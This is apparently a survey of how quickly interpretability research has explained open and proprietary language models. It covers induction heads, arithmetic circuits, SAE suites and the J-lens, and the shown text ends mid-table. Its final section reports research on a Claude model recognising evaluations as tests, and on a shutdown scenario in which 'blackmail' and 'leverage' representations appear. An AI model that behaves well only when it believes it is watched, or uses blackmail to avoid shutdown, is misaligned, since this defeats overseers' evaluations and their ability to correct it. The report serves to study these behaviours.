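Pythia's release date is slightly uncertain. The project's changelog, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, dates the current version to 3 April 2023. But EleutherAI's model card *pythia 70m* mentions an earlier public version, which the group retrained because some settings were inconsistent. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) leaves out the 2.8-billion-parameter model because its checkpoints might not match the published data order.

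*Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) appeared in the same month as the current version of Pythia. It used Pythia because researchers can see exactly what each model read during training and when. The paper examines which passages the models memorise, not which components memorise them, so it doesn't reach any of the milestones.

In November 2023, about seven months after Pythia's release, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues gave a first explanation of one of its behaviours. They described a circuit in Pythia-70M that continues common German letter sequences. One neuron detects German text, and neurons in later layers complete the sequences only when it is active. Using checkpoints saved during training, they found that the detector and the sequence-completing neurons formed separately and became connected afterwards.

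### When mechanisms form during training

Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, are the component whose first appearance in training is best established. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, at eight checkpoints. Induction heads appeared in all seven around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) likewise found that induction heads appeared in most of their models soon after 2 billion tokens.

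Yin and Steinhardt were interested in few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt, such as "hot: cold, big: small, tall:". Many researchers had credited this to induction heads. The other candidates were function vector heads, whose activations seem to encode the task itself. To score a head $a$, the researchers shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and then gave the head its average activation $\bar a$ from intact prompts:

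$$S(a) = P(y \mid \tilde p,\; a := \bar a) - P(y \mid \tilde p)$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt and $P(y)$ is the probability of the correct answer. For example, if the substitution raised that probability from 5% to 20%, the head would score 0.15.

Function vector heads appeared around training step 16,000, much later than induction heads. Ablating the function vector heads greatly reduced few-shot accuracy. Ablating induction heads that weren't also function vector heads reduced it only slightly more than ablating random heads, at least in models with over a billion weights.

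The checkpoints helped to explain why people had confused induction heads with function vector heads. Many function vector heads began as induction heads and changed function during training, and none changed in the other direction. In a finished model, the only sign of this change is a correlation between the induction and function vector scores. But the checkpoints alone would have been misleading, because few-shot accuracy started to rise at about the same time as the induction heads appeared, which could suggest that they caused the rise. Researchers needed ablation to find out which heads the trained model depends on.

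Tigges and colleagues looked in Pythia for GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, which chooses between names such as Mary and John. Name-mover heads emerged after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, during or just before the models learned the task. In the fully trained Pythia-160M, the circuit has the same broad stages as GPT-2's but no duplicate-token heads. Its copy suppression heads also help the model choose the right name, whereas those in GPT-2 make that choice less likely.

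For each stage, Tigges and colleagues divided the effect of ablating the proposed heads by the effect of ablating everything that could influence the next stage. The result was more than 70% for the heads that act directly on the answer and generally more than half for the other stages, which leaves a good deal unexplained. These figures aren't comparable with the 87% for GPT-2's circuit, which measures how well the circuit performs alone. Heads also changed roles during training. Head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion, but the circuit as a whole kept working in the same way.

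### Why the dates disagree

Researchers date induction much later when they look for features instead of heads. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) followed features through training with a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder trained on many checkpoints at once. In one middle layer of Pythia-6.9B, features for the previous token formed between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, but most induction features formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000, ten to a hundred times later than the induction heads.

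Both dates may be right. The test for heads uses random tokens repeated in the same order, which requires only plain copying. The features came from ordinary text and a single layer, and a model could easily have a head that copies long before that layer represents "this is a repetition" in a way a crosscoder can detect. Other features also keep changing late in training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports that features in Pythia-1B that began by detecting particular tokens came to detect more abstract grammatical categories, even after accuracy had levelled off.

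Dates that rely on the model's answers have another problem. A model's score for token $v$ is $\ell_v = h \cdot w_v$, where $h$ is the final list of numbers in the residual stream and $w_v$ is a row of weights that turns the list into a score for that token. If $h'$ and $w'_v$ are their values at a later checkpoint, the score has changed by

$$\ell'_v - \ell_v = (h' - h) \cdot w_v + h' \cdot (w'_v - w_v)$$

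So an answer can improve because the model represents more, or because it has become better at converting what it represents into words.

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, to separate what the model encodes from what it outputs. In Pythia-6.9B, a probe could tell almost perfectly by training step 512 whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, while the model's own choice between "is" and "are" was still no better than chance. Dating subject–verb agreement from the model's answers would therefore put it too late, though a successful probe doesn't prove that the model was already using the information.

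This lag is short compared with the full training run. He et al. found that Pythia's output weights reorganised mostly between steps 512 and 1,600, and that the gap closed on several tasks afterwards. But induction heads and name-mover heads also formed around the same time.

### Mechanisms in the Llama models

Meta announced Llama (then spelled LLaMA) in February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers who applied, but copies soon leaked. Llama 2 followed in July 2023, Llama 3 in April 2024, Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025. Without checkpoints from training, outsiders couldn't tell when a mechanism had formed, so they studied the finished models.

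| Version | Behaviour | Main method | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (as Alpaca) | Checking whether a price is within a range | Interchange interventions | May 2023 | Under 3 months |
| Llama 2 | Translating and completing single words | Logit lens | February 2024 | 7 months |
| Llama 3 | Arithmetic with two numbers | Patching and ablating neurons | October 2024 | 6 months |
| Llama 3.1 | Adding two numbers | Fitting curves to activations, then patching | February 2025 | 6 months |
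| Llama 2 | Few-shot learning | Ablating heads | February 2025 | 19 months |
| Llama 3 | Adding three numbers | Tracing a circuit | September 2025 | 17 months |

Alpaca is a version of LLaMA that Stanford researchers trained further to follow instructions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues asked it whether an amount fell between two limits, and proposed that it checks each limit separately and then combines the results. When they swapped the activations that supposedly held the result of one check, the answer usually changed as predicted. Their method searches for the directions that best fit the hypothesis, so this success is somewhat less impressive than if they had chosen the directions in advance.

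In the multilingual work, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama 2. When the model translated the French "fleur" into Chinese, for example, the English word "flower" was more probable in the middle layers, and the Chinese word became more probable only near the end. Wendler and colleagues suggested that the middle layers represent concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words because most of the training text was English. The result doesn't show that the model translates into English first.

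The logit lens only reads activations, so this result doesn't count as an explained behaviour. In late 2024, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues intervened on activations by patching them from one translation prompt into another. They could change the concept without changing the output language, or vice versa. Averaging a concept's activations over several languages improved the translation. This is much better evidence for shared concepts, and it came about 16 months after Llama 2's release.

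### Two accounts of arithmetic

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues concluded that Llama 3 does arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons in the later feed-forward layers respond to simple numerical patterns and raise the scores of all the answers that fit. For 90 + 68, one neuron might raise the scores of answers between 150 and 180, and another those of answers ending in 8. Together they raise 158, 168 and 178 the most, and other neurons help single out 158. In the 8-billion-parameter model, about 200 of the 14,336 neurons in each of these layers were enough to produce most correct answers. Ablating the neurons whose patterns matched a question reduced accuracy far more than ablating the same number of other neurons.

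The same researchers used Pythia-6.9B's checkpoints to check whether the heuristics replace some other method during training. They found heuristics in early checkpoints, and more appeared gradually as training continued.

Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed something tidier for Llama 3.1. They fitted each number's activations with a helix, a combination of a straight line and several circles:

$$h(a) \approx C\,\Big[a,\; \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\; \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_2},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_2},\; \dots\Big]^{\top}$$

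where the periods $T_i$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and $C$ is a matrix fitted to the data. On the circle with period 10, each unit is a turn of 36 degrees. The number 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180, and adding the angles gives 432, which is the same as 72 degrees, the position of 2. So adding angles gives the last digit of 12, and the other periods and the straight line supply the rest.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" replaced the activations for numbers with a helix fitted to them and found that much of their causal effect survived. Most of the detailed work was on GPT-J, an older open-weight model, and the evidence for Llama was weaker. The paper doesn't estimate how much of Llama's addition the helix account explains.

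The two explanations may describe the same computation at different levels, because a neuron that responds to sums ending in 8 could be detecting a position on the circle with period 10. But one group studied Llama 3 and the other Llama 3.1, with different prompts, so a fair comparison would have to test both explanations on the same questions. The first explanation was available after six months and the second after ten.

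Few-shot learning and three-number addition took longer. Yin and Steinhardt included the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in their study, and there too function vector heads mattered more than induction heads, even though the function vector heads scored low on the formula above. For addition, Mamidanna and colleagues traced how Llama 3 brings the three numbers to the last position, where it adds them. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) later had AI agents explain that circuit afresh, and the best agent described eight of its ten components correctly. The circuit was already public, so some of the agent's answers might have come from its training data.

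### The end of the Llama line

Researchers still use Llama 3 models even though Llama 4 is available. Khan and colleagues, for example, chose Llama-3-8B in 2026, two years after its release and a year after Llama 4's. Cost is probably one reason, since the smallest Llama 4 model has 109 billion weights, compared with 8 billion for Llama-3-8B. That Llama 4 model is also a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only some of its feed-forward parts for each token, so researchers would have to adapt methods developed on simpler designs.

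Pythia has stayed in use even longer. In 2026, He et al. used the models with 160 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) tracks features in the models with 160 million and 410 million. He et al. also used OLMo-2-7B, a newer model with public checkpoints, so Pythia is no longer the only choice for this kind of work.

In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model in a new family after Llama 4. Unless Meta lets outsiders download the weights, any milestone in understanding the model's internals would have to come from Meta. Researchers can keep studying the older Llama models either way.

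### Did access shorten the delay?

| Milestone | Pythia | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| First tools | At release (logit lens); 5 months for sparse autoencoders | At release (logit lens); 3 months for sparse autoencoders on Llama 3.1 |
| First explained behaviour | 7 months | Under 3 months for LLaMA if Alpaca counts; 6 months for Llama 3 |
| Catalogue of parts | Not reached after 3½ years | Not reached after more than 3½ years for LLaMA and 2½ for Llama 3 |
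| Whole-model account | Not reached | Not reached |

Researchers first explained a behaviour in these models much sooner after release than in GPT-2, where it took 3 years and 8 months. By 2023, they had interchange interventions, path patching and the logit lens, and they knew which questions were likely to be answerable. Tigges and colleagues started from a circuit that others had spent months finding in GPT-2. Access to weights can't explain the difference, because anyone could download GPT-2 small from the day of its release.

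Pythia's open training data does not seem to have led to an earlier first explanation, since researchers explained a behaviour in LLaMA sooner after its release without such data. This is weak evidence, because LLaMA was more capable and may have attracted more researchers. Pythia's data and checkpoints did allow researchers to find changes that happen during training, such as the change from induction heads to function vector heads.

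Some of the Llama results arrived before Meta released a successor to the model studied. The Alpaca study came out two months before Llama 2, and the logit lens study two months before Llama 3. Both arithmetic studies appeared after a successor was out. Llama 3.1 came out three months before the paper on Llama 3's heuristics, and Meta had released Llama 3.3 by the time the helix paper appeared.

Early access has made no visible difference to the later milestones. Ge and colleagues' crosscoders are among the broadest descriptions of Pythia's parts, with 98,304 features for the 160-million-parameter model and 32,768 for the 6.9-billion-parameter one. But each crosscoder covers only one layer, out of 12 in the smaller model and 32 in the larger. To assess how complex the features were, the researchers had a language model rate a random sample of 100.

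## How soon public analysis tools follow an open-weight release

Researchers can apply the logit lens to a new open-weight model on the day of its release, because it requires only the model's weights. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and transcoders take longer, because someone has to train new ones for each model. Their arrival is therefore a stricter version of the first-tools milestone.

These releases also differ in coverage. A full suite has an SAE or transcoder for every layer, while many smaller releases cover only one. With a single layer, researchers can see which features are present there, but they can't follow how the model builds one feature out of others.

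### Making a suite

The first step is to run a large amount of text through the model and save the activations at each layer. He, Shu and colleagues (2024) shuffled the saved activations before training *Llama Scope*, a suite for Llama 3.1 8B, because activations from the same document resemble each other and would make each training batch less varied.

The next step is to train a separate dictionary of features for each place in the network. In each of the 32 layers, He and colleagues covered four places: the attention output, the feed-forward output, the residual stream after the layer, and the step from the feed-forward layer's input to its output, which needs a transcoder. They trained two dictionaries for each place, one with about 32,000 features and one with about 128,000, for a total of 256 dictionaries.

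Training methods vary. In the basic SAE, the penalty on activity also pushes down the strength of features that ought to be active. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper on Google DeepMind's suite for Gemma 3, give each feature a threshold below which it counts as off, and penalise the number of active features instead of their strength:

$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

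Here $x$ is the activation, $\hat x$ is the reconstruction and $\lVert f(x) \rVert_0$ is the number of active features. In practice they mostly set a target for that number, such as 10 or 100, and penalised departures from it.

A suite can contain millions of features, so the labelling is automatic. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, from September 2024, describes how the company labelled features from one layer of Llama 3 8B. Goodfire collected passages that activated each feature at different strengths and asked Anthropic's Claude what they had in common. To test a label, it gave the label to a language model and checked whether the model could tell a passage that activates the feature from one that doesn't. In a harder version, the model had to pick the correct passage from four, and the other three came from features with similar labels.

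Makers usually upload the trained weights to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Many suites also appear on Neuronpedia, a public site where each feature has its own page. The page for one GPT-2 small feature, for example, has a label about cleanliness and tidiness in physical spaces. It lists "clean" and "linen" among the tokens whose scores the feature raises, and shows that the feature is active on 0.875% of tokens.

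### What a suite costs

The most detailed figures are for Google DeepMind's first suite, which covers Gemma 2. The announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), reports more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total. The team used about 15% of the computation needed to train the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and saved 20 pebibytes of activations (about 22.5 million gigabytes).

The suite's technical report, *Gemma Scope* (2024), puts the storage for one place in one layer of that model at about 100 tebibytes. This is easy to check. Each token produces 3,584 numbers of 4 bytes each, and the team saved activations for 8 billion tokens:

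$$8 \times 10^9 \times 3{,}584 \times 4 \approx 1.15 \times 10^{14}\ \text{bytes} \approx 104\ \text{TiB}$$

Training one SAE without waiting for data requires reading more than 1 gibibyte a second. At 1 gibibyte a second, a single pass over 100 tebibytes takes 28 hours. Even so, the team estimated that storing the activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs less than a tenth as much as running the model again to regenerate them once.

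The second suite was much larger. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) gives figures of about 110 petabytes of stored data, roughly five times as much as before, and over a trillion trained parameters. It also includes cross-layer transcoders, which are expensive because each layer's features can contribute to every later layer. A model with $L$ layers needs a set of output weights for each pair of layers:

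$$\frac{L(L+1)}{2}$$

A cross-layer transcoder needs 351 sets of decoder weights for the 26 layers of Gemma 3 1B, and 1,953 for the 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B. McDougall and colleagues reduced the computation by using specialised code and starting from dictionaries they had already trained for single layers, but they still made cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models.

Smaller groups can cover every layer by training on less text. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* has an SAE for each of the 64 layers of a 2026 model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its maker trained each SAE on 110 million tokens, roughly a seventieth of the 8 billion in the calculation above, using only text about coding. The maker built the suite to help train a small model that speeds up the large one, so anyone studying how Qwen3.8 handles ordinary conversation would probably need another suite.

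Using a finished suite takes far less computing than making one. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) used the Gemma Scope SAEs for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. All of its experiments took about 250 hours of processor time on a machine with four graphics processors.

### The dates

Each delay in the table runs from the day the developer released the model. For Qwen3.5, that is 16 February 2026, the date the research firm SemiAnalysis gives for the release of the series' first open-weight model. The suite for Qwen3.5 is *Qwen-Scope* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team.

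| Model | Release | First SAEs or transcoders | Maker | Layers covered | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 14 February 2019 | Early February 2024 | Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher | All 12 | About 1,810 |
| Pythia (70M and 410M) | 3 April 2023 | Mid-September 2023 | Cunningham and colleagues | Several | About 165 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 April 2024 | 25 September 2024 | Goodfire | 1 of 32 | 160 |
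| Gemma 2 9B | 27 June 2024 | 31 July 2024 | Google DeepMind (developer) | All 42 | 34 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 31 July 2024 | 31 July 2024 | Google DeepMind (developer) | All 26 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 July 2024 | 29 October 2024 | He and colleagues, Fudan University | All 32 | 98 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | April 2025 | Goodfire | 1 of 61 | 71–100 |
| Gemma 3 (1B to 27B) | 12 March 2025 | 19 December 2025 | Google DeepMind (developer) | All | 282 |
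| Qwen3 | 29 April 2025 | During 2025 | Hanna and colleagues | One transcoder per layer | At most 246 |
| Qwen3.5 (2B to 35B) | From 16 February 2026 | By May 2026 | Qwen team (developer) | All | At most 104 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2026 | Undated | Outside the company | All 64, coding text only | Unknown |

Some of these delays may be overestimates, because people upload SAEs without announcing them. Hugging Face has at least two undated releases for Qwen3.5. *REINS-SAE*, which accompanies a conference paper, covers all 32 layers of the 4-billion-parameter model, and *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* covers one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model. Either could have come out before *Qwen-Scope*.

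Only the Gemma 2 suite clearly arrived within seven weeks of its model's release. Seven weeks is the median time that a model has recently stayed the most capable. At that rate, the lead would change twice in the 98 days before the Llama 3.1 suite arrived, and nearly six times in the 282 days before the Gemma 3 suite did.

### Why some suites take longer

Only a model's developer can publish SAEs on the day of the model's release, because it can start training them beforehand. Google did this for Gemma 2 2B but not for Gemma 3, whose SAE suite took longer to appear than any other in the table except GPT-2's.

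One reason is probably that Gemma Scope 2 is much bigger. It covers five model sizes, each in a base and a chat version, whereas the first suite covered two sizes in full. The team's priorities had also changed. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that the team has deprioritised fundamental research on tools like SAEs but still hopes the suite will be useful to others. Even a well-funded developer may stop making suites if it loses interest in the method.

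Model size affects coverage more clearly than it affects delay. Goodfire's SAEs for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 came out about as fast as the Llama 3.1 suite, but they covered one layer. Google's *Gemma Scope* page on Hugging Face lists SAEs at three of the 46 layers of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. *Qwen-Scope* covers models with up to 35 billion parameters, while the first model released in the Qwen3.5 series has 397 billion. The most capable open-weight models tend to be large, so a short delay for a small model in the same family can give too favourable an impression.

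Mixture-of-experts models have been less of an obstacle than one might expect, because only their feed-forward layers are unusual and the SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* read the residual stream. The Qwen team used the same training procedure for two mixture-of-experts models as for five ordinary ones, and added wider dictionaries, with up to 64 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, to capture finer detail. Transcoders, which *Qwen-Scope* doesn't include, should be harder to adapt because they imitate the feed-forward layer itself.

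Funding also affects how long the tools last. Goodfire, a start-up, offered its Llama 3 SAE through a chat interface and a commercial-style API rather than as a research archive, and it had deprecated both services by February 2026. People can keep using weights they have downloaded even if the maker ends its service.

### Whether the delay is getting shorter

The largest drop in the table, from about 1,810 days for GPT-2 to about 165 for Pythia, is mostly due to when researchers began training SAEs on language models. Cunningham and colleagues were among the first to do so, in September 2023, about 1,670 days after GPT-2 small's release. GPT-2 small got its own suite of SAEs about 140 days later, which is close to the delays for Pythia and Llama 3.

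There is no clear trend after that. Google DeepMind's delay grew from 34 days to 282. *Qwen-Scope* covers both Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 in a single release, which came about a year after Qwen3 and at most 104 days after Qwen3.5. The delay is shorter for Qwen3.5 only because that series came out later.

The table also understates recent delays because it leaves out models that don't yet have an SAE or transcoder. The 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model is probably one of them. If nobody had made a suite for it by October 2026, the delay was already more than seven months.

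Researchers may also keep using older suites after newer ones come out. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026) uses models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The newest of these, Qwen3, was almost a year and a half old by then.

### What remains to be done once a suite exists

A suite gives researchers a long list of candidate parts, but most of them still need tested descriptions. One person checking the 30 million features in Gemma Scope at one a minute, for eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need 250 years. Many of those features overlap, and Barez and colleagues include duplicated features among the known failures of SAEs, so the number of distinct parts is also unclear.

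The automatic labels vary in quality. One Neuronpedia page labels a feature in Qwen3-32B "camouflage, factual, pseudocode examples, fiber bundle", which doesn't explain the feature. For a feature in Qwen3.5-4B, Neuronpedia displays several hundred words of the labelling model's reasoning instead of the intended label of 3 to 20 words. That text repeatedly mentions third-person pronouns, which fits the feature's examples. These two cases don't show how common bad labels are.

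Goodfire found a more systematic problem: its labelling was often poor for the features that most influenced Llama 3's answers. Many of these features are active on punctuation or on special tokens that mark the structure of a chat, and Claude tended to describe the token and miss what the feature stored about the surrounding text. The average score across all features could therefore be high even if the labels for the most influential ones were wrong. McDougall and colleagues also note that researchers haven't agreed on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality.

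Researchers may label a feature correctly and still not know how it affects the model's behaviour. Goodfire could reliably change Llama 3's behaviour using some features, while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. It suspects that some features are spread over several layers, so an SAE at one layer captures only part of them.

Most SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* are also limited because they come from base models, before the training that turns a model into an assistant. Evidence on how much this matters is mixed. McDougall and colleagues cite earlier work at Google DeepMind in which most features carried over from base to chat models, and they made their chat SAEs by adjusting the base ones. Goodfire, however, found that SAEs trained on a base model or on ordinary web text worked less well for chat.

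Suites of analysis tools have helped researchers explain some behaviours, but there is no success rate to report. Google DeepMind credits the first Gemma Scope with enabling research on hallucination, on finding hidden information in a model, and on training safer models, and gives one example of each. The hallucination study, from November 2024, explained one behaviour within five months of Gemma 2's release. Ferrando and colleagues found features that indicate whether the model recognises a name. By changing these features, they could make the model refuse questions it was able to answer, or invent facts about names it didn't recognise.

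The Qwen team's own example is simpler. A Qwen3 model sometimes slipped into Chinese while answering in English, and the team found a Chinese-language feature that was highly active when this happened. To suppress it, they changed the residual stream $h$ to

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

where $d$ is the feature's direction and $\alpha$ is a negative number. The Chinese text disappeared. This locates a cause of the problem, but it doesn't explain why the feature became active in the middle of an English answer.

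Other studies took longer to appear. The research on planning in Gemma 2 came out in August 2025, a year after the suite it used. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, which uses Hanna and colleagues' transcoders, came out in April 2026, about a year after Qwen3. Researchers don't always need a suite. Both accounts of arithmetic in the Llama models came from work on neurons and raw activations.

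## Studies of production models by their own developers

OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of GPT-4 and Claude private, so nobody else can make analysis tools for these models. Both companies have published large studies of models then in use.

### Features in Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

Anthropic released Claude 3 Sonnet on 4 March 2024. On 21 May, 78 days later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) showed that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could find meaningful features in it. Anthropic had introduced its version of the method eight months earlier, on a very small transformer, and nobody knew then whether it would work on a model of commercial size.

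The largest SAE had 34 million features, all for the residual stream at the model's middle layer. Many responded to a concept rather than a particular word. The same feature could be active for one idea in several languages, and even in pictures, although the SAE was trained only on text. The Golden Gate Bridge feature came from this study.

Most of these results concern what Claude 3 Sonnet represents, not how it uses that information. Templeton and colleagues came closest to explaining a behaviour when they studied how the model answers a question about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They found features for the intermediate facts, such as California, and used ablation to check that these features contributed to the answer, Sacramento. But they had an SAE at only one layer, so they couldn't trace how the model computed those features or how later layers used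 them.

OpenAI published its study of GPT-4 on 6 June 2024, almost 15 months after releasing the model. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features, also on a single layer, using the variant with a fixed number of active features per token. The features they displayed included one for human imperfection and one for rising prices. Substituting the SAE's output for the real activations made GPT-4 clearly worse at predicting text, and the study didn't trace any of GPT-4's behaviour from start to finish. OpenAI released SAEs for GPT-2 small but not the one for GPT-4.

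### Attribution graphs and a planned rhyme

In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic mapped some of the connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's lightweight model at the time. Their study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, came out 156 days after the model. It uses attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how the features active on one prompt influence each other and the answer. Making one takes five steps:

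1. Train a cross-layer transcoder for the model. This only has to happen once.
2. Run the model on a prompt and record which features are active. Hold the attention patterns fixed at their values for that prompt, and add the transcoder's reconstruction error as a separate term. The substitute network now gives exactly the same output as the model, but only for this prompt.
3. Calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one.
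4. Remove everything that has little influence on the answer, group features with similar meanings, and label the groups.
5. Suppress or strengthen features in the original model, and check that its output changes as the graph predicts.

The third step is fairly simple because, with attention fixed, the contributions add up. The total input to a later feature $t$ is

$$u_t = b_t + \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

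where $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature $s$, $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to $t$, and $b_t$ is a constant. The sum also includes the prompt's tokens and the error terms. The graph shows each product $a_s w_{s \to t}$ as an arrow. With invented numbers, a feature with activation 4 and a connection of 0.5 gets an arrow of 2, and one with activation 10 and a connection of 0.01 gets an arrow of 0.1, which step 4 would probably remove.

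Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph suggested that Haiku, although it produces one token at a time, found possible rhymes before writing the second line rather than only at the last word. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. They received input from features for the sound of "it", and the "rabbit" feature then influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, Haiku wrote a different line, ending in "habit".

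The intervention matters because the graph describes the substitute network, and Haiku might work differently. With the intervention, this is a good example of a first explained behaviour. The explanation came about five months after release, close to the six months that outsiders needed for Llama 3, so private access didn't produce an explanation much sooner in this case. It did allow researchers to explain a behaviour in a model whose weights were never public.

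The study by Lindsey and colleagues covers about ten kinds of behaviour, including arithmetic, medical diagnosis and refusals. Willison (2025), in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, highlighted the finding that Haiku uses similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. When Haiku described how it did addition, its description bore little resemblance to the method the researchers found. They got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and each graph covers one prompt.

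### The Jacobian lens and an unspoken spider

A newer method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, lists the words that a model's activations make it more likely to say. It needs far fewer resources and applies to any prompt, but it reveals less about connections. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published on 6 July 2026. Most experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The researchers repeated the main ones on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and used Opus 4.6 for a few.

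The J-lens works as follows:

1. Take the residual stream $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. Calculate how a tiny change in each of its numbers would affect the final layer, both at that position and at later ones. Mathematicians call the resulting table of effects a Jacobian.
2. Average these tables over many positions in 1,000 prompts, so that what remains is the usual effect and not the effect in one particular context:

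$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

3. Multiply a new activation by this average, then use the model's own output weights $W_U$ to turn the result into a probability for every token:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

4. Read off the tokens with the highest probabilities.

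The older logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ changes nothing. Early layers use a different format from the last layer, so the logit lens often gives unreadable results for them.

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it ranks high in the J-lens at the middle layers. To test whether the model uses it, Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the activation lay along the direction for "spider" and how much along the direction for "ant", then swapped the two amounts and left everything else the same. The model's answer changed to "6".

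On 50 prompts of this kind, the swap produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals worked at layers about 17% earlier than swapping the numbers. If the "spider" direction already contained some of "8", so that swapping it just swapped the answers, both swaps should have worked at the same layers.

Gurnee and colleagues compare these word-like directions to a global workspace, which in one theory of the brain is a small store of information that many separate processes can read. They call the store in Claude the J-space. In one experiment, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model read a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent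 Spanish. The model seems to use the J-space to report and reason about the language, but can write in that language by some other route.

### Outside checks of the lens

Anthropic released code for the method, and Neuronpedia has a demonstration of the spider question on Qwen, an open-weight model. The most useful outside check is *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, whom Anthropic invited to review the paper. Nanda reports that his team replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. He is convinced that models store intermediate results in some kind of working memory and that the J-lens gives partial access to it. He is less sure about the finer details. On some Qwen prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, as one would expect if the objection about "spider" and "8" were right. He also expects the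 lens to miss important concepts and produce many false positives.

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, by a self-described beginner, reports that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. One test compared how well the lenses predicted the model's next token, which is a poor test of a tool for finding words like "spider" that the model uses without saying them. But the J-lens also did worse at predicting the five tokens after that, which should have suited it better. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and the logit lens is known to work unusually well on it, so this is weak evidence about Claude, though it suggests that the J-lens may not work on every model.

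Anthropic also asked Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, to comment. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they and their colleagues see many parallels with the brain but want more evidence that information enters the J-space in the same sudden, all-or-nothing way. Even if the brain comparison is wrong, the spider experiment is still evidence about how Claude answers the question.

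### Analyses for a model's release

When Anthropic releases a model, it also publishes a system card, a report on how it tested the model. The card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in September 2025, was the first to use mechanistic interpretability to check for unwanted aims. The researchers wanted to know whether the model behaved well in tests partly because it recognised them as tests. They found internal representations related to fake or suspicious situations, and when they suppressed some of these, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. Anthropic published this finding when it released the model.

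Gurnee and colleagues later examined the same question in more detail. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and learns that an executive plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. The J-lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail" while the model read about the affair, but it also showed "fake" and "fictional". The researchers ablated the directions for words like "fake" and "fictional" and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

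| | Unmodified model | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Said that the scenario was a test | 71% | 3% |
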